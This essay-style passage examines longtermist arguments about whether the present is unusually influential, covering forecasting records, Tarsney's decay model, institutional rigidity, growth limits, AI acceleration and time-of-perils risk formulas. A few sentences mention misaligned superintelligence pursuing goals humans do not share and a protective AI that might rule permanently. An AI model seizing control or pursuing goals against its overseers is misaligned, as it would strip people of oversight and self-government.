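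| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear proliferation: average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Even at 25 years, the forecasts were better than the simple rule on both topics. Proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise did not help, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up article, compared how many false alarms each group raised for a given number of correct warnings.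 It also found that experts did better than non-experts on proliferation, at every level of caution, but not on borders.

These results are evidence against the view that politics is completely unpredictable after a few years. But Tetlock and colleagues are careful about how far they generalize them. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm. The samples were small, and participants had about a minute to consider each country. The probability scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 2% chance had to round it to zero.

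The study is least reassuring about rare catastrophes, which matter most to many longtermists. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from one outcome whose probabilities were right. For the next 100 years, the experts gave 40% and the non-experts 42%, and nobody can score those forecasts until 2097.

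In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much from the available evidence about past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their results against, so a good record might only mean that they had chosen easy questions.

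None of this evidence shows whether foresight has improved through history. Tetlock's forecasters all made their forecasts within a nine-year period, and nobody has a comparable set from 1600. Predicting the effect of an action is also harder in one respect than predicting an event such as a North Korean nuclear test. A donor who funds arms-control research has to compare what will happen with what would have happened without the grant, and even after 25 years nobody can observe the second outcome.

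### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

No one has tested forecasts over the periods that longtermists care about. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, knows of no body of forecasts covering more than a century. He asks whether prediction is too difficult for longtermism to hold even if the future is enormously valuable. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries at most.

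Tarsney concentrates on attempts to put the world into a better state that then lasts. The hard part is finding a lasting difference that matters. If you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, you can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but it won't do anyone any good. Tarsney uses the survival of civilisation as his example, partly because it is easier to quantify than a change in political institutions or moral values.

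Suppose research prevents a pandemic that would have ended civilisation. If a war destroys civilisation 5,000 years later, the research has no further benefits. The research might also stop making a difference if another intelligent species would have evolved after the pandemic, because there would then be a civilisation either way. As Elliott Thornley explains in a *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that, from a thousand years onwards, they have a constant chance r of happening each year. The chance that a difference lasts another t years is then (1 − r)^t, and it lasts about 1/r years on average.

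Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Pandemic research would slightly increase the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. He calculates that $1 million buys about two trillionths of all the work people will do in that time. He deliberately uses a very low estimate of how much this would raise the chance of survival, two in a hundred trillion.

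If people stay on Earth and their number stops growing, the expected benefit of the research is roughly

p × v / r

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the value of civilisation per year. According to Thornley, the research beats the health programme in this model only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one in 83 million per year. The arithmetic is easy to check. A world with 6 billion years of healthy life each year would produce about 5 × 10^17 of them in 83 million years, and two in a hundred trillion of that is 10,000, the same as the health programme. Tarsney thinks that a civilisation confined to Earth would probably face a higher risk than this.

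The result is very different if people settle other star systems. Settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value grows in the same way, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r, so halving the annual risk r multiplies the benefit by sixteen instead of two. In this model, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135%, or one in 7,400, per year. Thornley reports that Tarsney considers this near the top of the plausible range for r. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, more than thirteen times the threshold. The research would therefore have the higher expected value only if later centuries were much safer than that.

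Less cautious assumptions make the longtermist case much stronger. If $1 million reduced risk by one in ten billion and the later civilisation were a hundred times as valuable as today's, the research would come out ahead even if civilisation stayed on Earth, as long as r was below about 0.6% a year. Uncertainty about the model also strengthens the case, because a small chance of a vast future can dominate the calculation. In one of Tarsney's examples, the research comes out more than a hundred billion times better because of a scenario that he gives a probability of about one in a trillion. Thornley warns that many people distrust expected value when the answer depends on such tiny probabilities.

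Tarsney's challenge affects the knowledge premise because influence on the far future depends on both p and r. Someone who understands pandemics can knowingly increase p in ways that nobody in 1600 could, but this knowledge does not automatically make the effects last. If r is high, no era has much predictable influence on the distant future, and influentialness depends mostly on how much good people can do for those who live soon after them. Influentialness could still rise, as MacAskill's check with present people suggests, but for reasons that have little to do with importance. If r is low, an increase in p can be enormously valuable, and the growth of knowledge since 1600 could have raised importance a great deal.

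The challenge is also weaker for preventing extinction than for most other long-term plans. Someone who prevents extinction need only expect that people will probably still exist in a million years and that their lives will be good on balance. They do not need to predict which governments or religions will exist then. Someone who founds a religion to improve the distant future, by contrast, has to predict how its followers will interpret it for thousands of years. The knowledge premise is therefore most secure for a fairly narrow set of actions.

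The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Tarsney in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). He argues that expectations about the future a billion years from now should not influence us at all, because every action has so many possible good and bad consequences that we can't justifiably expect any action to have a non-negligible benefit that far ahead. If he is right, influentialness over such a period is effectively zero today, however much power we have. But his claim concerns only the actions available to us now, so someone who accepts it could still believe that people with much better knowledge will one day have such influence.

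## Arguments that earlier decisions matter more, or that importance will peak

Earlier people act first, though later people may have more knowledge and power. Today's civilisation is also small compared with what it could become, lives on a single planet, and has an economy growing at a rate that cannot last. These facts suggest that the importance of each era's decisions may already be falling, or that it will peak and then fall.

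### Earlier people shape later people

People can affect those who come after them but not those who came before. A woman who lived 100,000 years ago may have affected who was born in every later generation. This suggests that each generation should have less influence than the one before.

MacAskill accepts that later people have fewer future lives to affect, but argues that this makes little difference. The first person who ever lives has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the person halfway through. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If ten thousand trillion are still to come, as in MacAskill's calculation for a small population on Earth, the first person had only 0.001% more lives ahead of her than we do, and even a slight improvement in knowledge could make up for that.

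How many more lives the first person had ahead of her than a later person does depends on how long the future is and when the later person lives. If only 25 billion people are still to come, the first person had 125 billion ahead of her, five times as many as we have. Once 99% of all people have lived, the number still to come is only a hundredth of what it was for the first person. Importance should therefore fall towards the end of history, unless the last people could have prevented the end, in which case all the lives that would have followed also depended on them.

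MacAskill's reply also leaves out how much someone can do for each later life. Early decisions can determine which options later people have. Suppose a founding generation chooses between two constitutions. Under one, the next generation will choose between futures worth 9 and 10, and under the other, between futures worth 0 and 1. The founders' choice makes a difference of about 9 and their successors' a difference of only 1, even though both generations have almost the same number of lives ahead.

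However, choosing among options can matter more than setting them. Suppose instead that one constitution gives the next generation a choice between outcomes worth 0 and 10, the other gives it a choice between 0 and 2, and that generation is equally likely to choose well or badly. The founders are then choosing between expected values of 5 and 1, a difference of 4. If they pick the better constitution, their successors' choice makes a larger difference, 10, because the founders left so much open.

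The effects of early decisions may also fade. If effects typically last 10,000 years, the first person and someone born a million years later can each affect about 10,000 years of human lives, so acting first gives no advantage. Earlier decisions therefore matter more because they come first only if their effects last and they leave little for later people to settle.

### Shrinking shares

As civilisation grows, each person becomes a smaller part of it. By a common estimate, about 4 million people were alive when farming began, compared with 8 billion today, so the average person's share of humanity was 2,000 times larger then than it is now. If people settled just 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each as now live on Earth, the average person's share would be 100 million times smaller than today.

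The same is true of money. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, a fixed sum's share of it will shrink to about a fiftieth of its present size in 200 years. A donor can avoid this by investing at a return above the growth rate, but someone who can only offer their own time cannot. MacAskill believes that the small size of today's civilisation should substantially raise our confidence that we live at the hinge of history, though not enough to make the claim likely.

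A group's share of the population matters most when people compete for influence. A thousand campaigners for a new moral idea would have been one in 4,000 people at the start of farming, but would be one in 8 million now. Share matters much less when the work a task requires doesn't depend on population size. Finding the large asteroids near the Earth takes about the same number of telescopes whether the world has one billion people or ten billion.

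MacAskill argues that people in a galactic civilisation may have less influence than we do because each of them would be a smaller share of the population. But that share has been shrinking for most of history, and he thinks people's influence has been rising since at least 1600. World population has grown about fifteenfold since then. If influence is proportional to a person's share of the population, it can have risen only if better knowledge and opportunities made people more than fifteen times as effective. That is plausible, given that people in 1600 didn't know asteroids existed. But if knowledge eventually levels off while the population keeps growing, each person's influence would peak and then decline.

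Even then, the importance of the whole era need not fall, and some people would still have far more influence than the average. Arkhipov was one of about 3 billion people in 1962, but his share of the population is a very poor guide to how much depended on him.

### Institutions that harden with age

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass. People can still blow it into many shapes, but at some point it may cool and set, or shatter. He calls a society or institution plastic when people can easily change it, and he describes a common pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". If whole civilisations follow this pattern, early generations will settle much of what later ones have to live with. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser calls three claims contentious: that history shows this pattern, that society is relatively plastic now,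 and that people can shape the values of the future.

The US Constitution fits the pattern well. Delegates wrote it in about four months in 1787. Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years but only once in the past fifty. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what’s stopping us?* (2026), its 27 amendments give it one of the lowest amendment rates in the world. A delegate in 1787 could therefore do far more to shape American government than a typical senator can today.

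In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with Patel, MacAskill gave the US Constitution and the Christian church as examples of new institutions whose founders fixed norms for a long time. He said this can be very good or very dangerous. Americans once proposed an amendment to protect slavery, and he thinks making it permanent would have been horrible.

But the Constitution also shows that a rigid order can become open again. Americans did not amend it between 1804 and 1865. After the Civil War they added three amendments in five years, which abolished slavery, gave citizenship to almost everyone born in the country and barred states from denying people the vote because of their race. Attachment to the old order may even have helped. An essay in UnHerd (2023) contrasts the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who rejected the constitutional settlement, with Abraham Lincoln, who also hated slavery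 but urged Americans to support the Constitution. It argues that looking back to the founding has, at key moments, helped Americans transform their country.

The political scientist Stephen Skowronek thinks the Constitution lost its flexibility much later. He argues that the inclusion of previously excluded groups in the 1960s and 1970s may have ended the system's capacity to adapt, as Beaumont explains in *The Unbound Constitution Reconsidered* (2026). Beaumont questions whether this describes what happened afterwards. If Skowronek is right, the crucial loss of flexibility came nearly two centuries after the founding, at a time of great moral progress.

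An institution's rigidity also depends on how hard its rules make it to revise, not only on its age. Americans have often revised their state constitutions and have replaced some of them. The Harvard Gazette recounts that one delegate in nineteenth-century Missouri wanted a new constitution every 14 years. The federal Constitution is much harder to change, since three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment. People who make an institution easy to revise can leave their successors with nearly as much influence as they had.

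Much older and broader social orders have also become open to change. MacAskill notes that in 1600 educated Europeans still had a worldview centred on God. Christianity had by then dominated much of the continent for more than a thousand years. Parfit thought that religious belief had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that only recently had a majority openly disbelieved.

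Even a small yearly chance of reopening adds up over a long period. If a rigid order has a 0.1% chance of reopening each year, it will probably survive the next century unchanged. But the chance that it stays closed for 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Hardening can therefore make decisions less important for centuries without settling the long-run future. An order could settle it only if the chance of reopening fell almost to zero, which AI might make possible.

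MacAskill thinks the present is unusually open to change. He told Patel that people can now communicate instantly across the world and still hold many different moral views, so any of several views might become dominant. That openness could end if a single government or culture enforced one ideology everywhere. He thought this was not very likely this century, but put the chance at perhaps 10%.

If it doesn't happen, people will keep founding new institutions, each of which will be easy to change at first. Importance would then peak repeatedly. It would fall for good only if people stopped founding institutions that mattered, or if existing institutions could block new ones.

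### Life on a single planet

Parfit's concern was that a civilisation on a single planet is exposed to single disasters. Such a civilisation is also closely connected, because almost anyone can now send a message to almost anyone else within seconds. A message would take more than four years to reach the nearest other solar system and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. No leader or activist could hope to influence a whole galactic civilisation as quickly as they can influence the Earth.

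Distance would also help settlements stay different from one another. MacAskill told Patel that once technology had matured, a settled solar system would be very hard for outsiders to conquer. Its people could pursue their own idea of a good life for a very long time, whatever others decided. Each decision would then affect a smaller share of civilisation than a similar decision on Earth does now.

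But the combined importance of everyone's decisions would not have to fall. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of choosing tyranny while everyone lives under one government. If people instead formed a thousand equally valuable civilisations, each with an independent 10% chance, about a hundred would probably become tyrannies. The expected loss is a tenth of the future's value in both cases, but a reformer who prevented tyranny in one of the thousand civilisations would save only a thousandth of the future's value.

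MacAskill doubts that settling other planets would make humanity much safer. He puts the risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a million per century, even if nobody tries to prevent it. Such a collision probably wouldn't kill everyone. Many mammals survived the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and humans live in a much wider range of environments than most species and have the technology to endure a long cold period.

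If a collision destroyed industrial civilisation, MacAskill thinks people would very probably rebuild it. Farming began independently in several places, and people needed only thousands of years to get from farming to industry. People would also still have fuel, since a single American coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle, has 1.2 billion tons of recoverable coal, more than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830.

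The larger risks come from people and what they build. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans and pursues goals they do not share. MacAskill argues that such an AI could destroy two settled planets almost as easily as one. Settling other planets would also offer little protection against a lasting totalitarian government, a mistaken moral view that everyone comes to accept, or a sufficiently powerful doomsday cult.

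Suppose the risk per century is 10%, with nine percentage points from dangers that would reach every planet and one from local disasters. A second self-sufficient planet would remove nearly all of the local risk, but the total would still be just over 9%. The benefit would be larger if engineered pandemics were the main danger, because a voyage to Mars takes months and settlers could isolate new arrivals.

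Even if settling space ends the most important period, that period may last a long time. MacAskill thinks people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then mainly within the solar system for considerably longer. Light takes about an hour to cross the asteroid belt's full width, so a government or movement could still influence people throughout the solar system. So although living on a single planet may make the present unusual in a future of billions of years, this century could be one of hundreds that are unusual in the same way.

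### Limits to growth

The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year, and MacAskill shows that even a much lower rate could not continue for long by historical standards. Suppose that output grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, and multiplying this by 10,000 gives 86, so output would grow by a factor of about 10^86. The galaxy has very roughly 10^67 atoms. Output per atom would therefore be

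10^86 / 10^67 = 10^19

times the output of today's entire world economy. At 2% growth, the economy would reach one present world output per atom after about 7,800 years. At 3.5% it would take only about 4,500.

Growth must slow down eventually, even if people can create value without using more materials. MacAskill notes that the US economy grew by about 50% over 20 years without using more energy, but it is hard to see how people could get ten billion billion times today's world output from a single atom. He also admits that nobody can compare wealth precisely over such long periods, since the rich can now buy many things that did not exist in the past but can no longer buy dodo meat. The calculation also doesn't show when growth will slow.

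The argument that fast growth makes the present important goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, and MacAskill considers it the strongest reason to think our time is unusually influential. Certain technologies, such as AI or very dangerous weapons, may determine how the future goes. When people invent things faster, they are more likely to invent one of these in any given century. Suppose a civilisation will make 1,000 major inventions, 500 of them during two centuries of rapid growth and the rest spread evenly over the next 10,000 years. A decisive technology that is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 has a 25% chance of appearing in each fast century but only a 0.5% chance in each slow one.

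This would favour our century over one in the distant future, but not over the centuries close to it. MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. If they spread that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries, each century gets only 0.1%. Growth may also be slowing in the richest countries, and forecasts of falling population suggest it could slow further. Slower growth would spread the remaining inventions over more centuries. Rapid change also makes it harder to plan far ahead, so the period of fastest change may not be when people can do the most good.

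This century would stand out if economic growth sped up enough to reach its limits soon. Karnofsky makes this argument in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop weakened about two centuries ago, when people began to use extra wealth to live better instead of to have more children. AI that could do research might restore it, because people could spend extra wealth on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky believes that if growth accelerated again as it has in the past, the economy could reach its limits within this century.

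### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

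To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching the torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

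If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people cannot think or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine technology advancing at its actual speed from 1925 to 2025 while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

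Compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would raise the stakes of each year tenfold, but people might do less good with the same decisions. Suppose that 10% of the future's value depends on decisions about a century's worth of new technology, and that at the normal pace, careful thought raises the chance of choosing well by 20 percentage points. In the compressed decade, it would raise that chance by less because people would have less time to think.

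| | Normal century | Fast decade, less careful thought | Fast decade, almost no careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the future's value at stake per year | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Increase in the chance of choosing well | 20 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Expected gain per year | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Expected gain over the whole period | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Pivotality per year rises tenfold in both fast decades. The good that careful thought can do per year rises 2.5-fold in the first and falls by half in the second, but the total over the whole period falls in both. AI advisers could improve these figures, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. They also argue that people can carry out some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, only if they start before the acceleration. Careful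 people might therefore be able to do the most good in the years just before the fast decade.

Ord doubts that AI will speed up its own development so dramatically. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he called an explosive rise in AI capabilities unlikely, but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI. He argued that AI research involves much more than programming, including deciding what to try and finding new designs that solve long-standing problems, and he saw little evidence that AI could do this. So even if programming became instant, advanced AI might not arrive much sooner.

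If AI could replace human researchers completely, Ord thinks an explosion would be quite plausible but not certain. Progress might level off as AI approached some limit or became too complex to improve easily. He cites a rough guess by his colleague Tom Davidson that AI might make about five years of progress in a single year before starting to plateau. He also suggests that even an extremely intelligent AI might begin like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. Running more copies would not help it learn from events that had not yet happened. He thinks this could delay its full effect by six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

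Ord is also unsure when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he notes that over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, yet experts still disagree widely. He concludes that people should spread their expectations over a broad range of dates. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a century away.

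Davidson's guess is about progress in AI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario is about technology in general, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Five years of AI progress in one year could still produce systems that greatly speed up other research, depending on how capable AI was at the start. If Ord's doubts are right, the fast decade would still come, but later, in the 2040s or the next century, or in a less extreme form. If no such acceleration ever comes, decisive technologies could arrive at any point in the thousands of years before growth reaches its limits, and there would be no particular reason to expect them this century.

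## How survival risk changes the importance of a period

People who think the present is unusually important often point to the danger of extinction. Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an existential catastrophe could happen in our time, that humanity could not recover from it, and that people can act to prevent it. Preventing one could therefore be worth as much as humanity's whole future. But the value of that future depends on later dangers. If humanity survives this century only to face the same danger in every later century, it probably has a short future to protect. MacAskill therefore argues that the time of perils supports the hinge-of-history claim only if the danger is both unusual and reducible.

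### When the risk never changes

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of this problem, which the philosopher David Thorstad extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and again in *High risk, low reward*. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving the first three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

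v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 10% per century, the future is worth 9v. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get the value of this century plus the value of a future with the same risk as before, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The expected gain is

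f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. In a more dangerous world, people have more risk to remove, but the future they are saving is shorter by the same proportion. Cutting the risk by a tenth gains 0.1v, where v is the value of one extra century, whether the risk falls from 10% to 9% or from 1% to 0.9%. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

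Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. Thorstad shows that on this comparison, a higher permanent risk makes a period less important. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in this century alone gains 0.05v if the risk is otherwise 20% in every century, but 0.5v if it is otherwise 2%. He concludes that people who believe existential risk is high and will stay high should think it less valuable to reduce, not more.

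If we measure a century's importance by the gain from cutting its risk by a tenth, importance stays constant when risk is constant. When risk rises, importance rises too, but not by much. For example, if the risk is 5% this century and 10% in every later one, the gain is 0.05v this century and 0.1v in each later one. The gain for any century cannot exceed 0.1v as long as no later century is safer.

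### When safety follows danger

Suppose instead that the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, which is worth 10v. That is a hundred times the gain from the same cut when the 10% risk lasts forever. People in the next century would gain only 0.1v by cutting their own risk by a tenth.

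The general formula is f × v × (this century's risk / the risk in later centuries). The present's importance comes from how much more dangerous it is than the centuries after it.

A time of perils could also last for several centuries. If N dangerous centuries remain, counting the present one, and S is the value of the safe future that follows them, the gain from cutting this century's risk is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

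The first part is the value of the additional dangerous centuries that people can expect to live through. The second part is usually much larger and comes from the higher chance of reaching safety. The table shows the results if the risk is 10% for ten centuries and 0.1% after that.

| Century | Risk | Gain from cutting the risk by a tenth, for people who reach that century | Chance of reaching it | Gain weighted by that chance |
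|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 3.9v | 100% | 3.9v |
| Fifth | 10% | 5.9v | 66% | 3.9v |
| Tenth | 10% | 10v | 39% | 3.9v |
| Eleventh | 0.1% | 0.1v | 35% | 0.03v |

Importance rises during the dangerous centuries, because each generation has fewer dangers left to survive before reaching safety, and drops a hundredfold once they end. Someone in the ninth dangerous century could look back on eight centuries of rising importance and wrongly expect the trend to continue.

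However, the first and tenth centuries are almost equally important when judged from the first. Humanity has a 34.9% chance of surviving all ten centuries, and cutting the risk in any one century by a tenth raises that chance to 35.3%. The tenth century's higher figure of 10v applies only if humanity survives until then. A first-century donor who could cut the risk by a tenth either immediately or nine centuries later would therefore have little reason to wait.

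The present is much more important than later centuries only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad gives the example of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, and let v be the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and only 0.1v if it lasts fifty.

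Nobody knows how low the later risk could be. In a discussion of *The discount rate is not zero*, one commenter suggested about one in a million per century for a civilisation that had reached safety. If risk fell to that level after a single century at 10%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 10,000v instead of 10v. Even a 1% chance of such a safe future would make the expected gain about 100v, a thousand times the gain under a permanent 10% risk. Showing that lasting safety is unlikely is therefore not enough to reject the view that the present is astronomically important. But the answer then depends on a scenario that will probably never happen, as it does in Tarsney's calculations.

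### Wisdom, space and protective AI

Those who believe in a time of perils, when risk is high but will later fall, need to explain why it will fall, because high risk now is not itself a reason to expect safety later. If new technology has made the present dangerous, one might expect even newer technology to make the future worse.

If power has outpaced wisdom, as Ord argues, greater wisdom could reduce the risk. He hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad replies that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce risk by the large factor their view requires. More patient governments would help, for example, but voters might reject one much more patient than they are.

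Thorstad also tries to estimate an upper limit on what unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's population has reason to protect that 5%. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it would treat existential risk as at most twenty times as important as the country does, an increase he considers far too small.

This argument limits how much stronger the motive to reduce risk would become, but the risk itself could fall further. A united world might have no wars between great powers, for instance, which would almost entirely remove some dangers. Even if the risk fell only twentyfold, from 10% to 0.5% per century, the present would be twenty times as important as each century that followed. That would be enough to reverse a rising trend, but not to make the present astronomically important.

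Settling other planets would do little about human-made dangers, and Ord puts the risk from natural dangers at only about one in 10,000 for the next century. The distance between stars could eventually give people years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another system, but Thorstad points out that this protection is many millennia away.

Advanced AI might also end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks, as Bostrom has suggested. Thorstad leaves this argument aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many separate questions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea that AI will quickly improve itself far beyond human intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

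Protective AI might not need to improve that quickly, since slower progress might still help people detect new pathogens or enforce treaties. But an entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to rule permanently, which would make later decisions less important even if nobody was in danger.

### Whether richer societies would choose safety

Some economists think that pollution rises as a country gets richer and then falls, because people who already have plenty would rather have clean air than consume a little more. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

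Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's original model, risk came from consumption, whereas most people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think it comes from technology. Putting more people to work on safety may also achieve little without new technology, which can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

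Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, present a new model that they believe withstands this criticism. In the new model, technology itself makes the world more dangerous. The level of technology, A, grows steadily and determines how much people could consume. Society chooses what share of this, x, to keep, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk of an existential catastrophe is

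risk = d × A^α × x^β

where d, α and β are constants. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society does nothing about safety, the risk doubles. If society also halves x, people consume as much as they did before and the risk falls by half.

Early on, people are so poor that they value extra consumption highly and give up none of it for safety, so the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Eventually they start to give up some consumption for safety, and the risk falls even though technology keeps adding new dangers. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could.

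In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity's chance of survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. They set γ to 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, doubling someone's consumption makes each further unit worth about 65% less to them. When γ is greater than 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the best policy.

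In their simulation, the present annual risk is about 0.1%, or 9.5% per century. It starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% is only an illustration.

With their numbers, risk falls slowly in the long run, by about 0.4% a year. It therefore takes roughly 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the total remaining risk comes after the peak. If reaching safety is equally valuable whenever it happens, the importance of reducing risk would peak around the middle of this century and then decline gradually over several centuries, rather than dropping a hundredfold all at once as it does in the simpler model.

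In the model, risk can fall even if people don't care much about the distant future. In the simulation, society gives 2% less weight to each successive year, and the risk still falls because richer people personally have more to lose. This partly answers Thorstad's doubts about patience.

However, the model assumes that β is greater than α, which means society can always use new wealth to reduce risk without consuming less than before. If this is false, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero. Thorstad's asteroid example gives a reason to worry that safety measures may not always keep up with the dangers they are meant to control.

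The model also assumes that society chooses the best policy by its own standards. But any country that pays to reduce a global risk shares the benefit with every other country, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) similarly predicts that markets and governments will spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because much of the benefit goes to future generations.

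Suppose there are twenty equal countries, each considering only its own citizens. Each would then act as if preventing a catastrophe were worth a twentieth of its true value. On a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, the risk would keep rising for about a century longer, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to a few per cent at most.

A participant in a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that rivalry may lead even rich countries to develop dangerous technology, because they fear being conquered. Growing wealth makes a time of perils plausible only if countries can also cooperate.

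Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the model mainly to argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain because some risk remains every year. But if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, stagnation is safest, and faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

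### What the simple model leaves out

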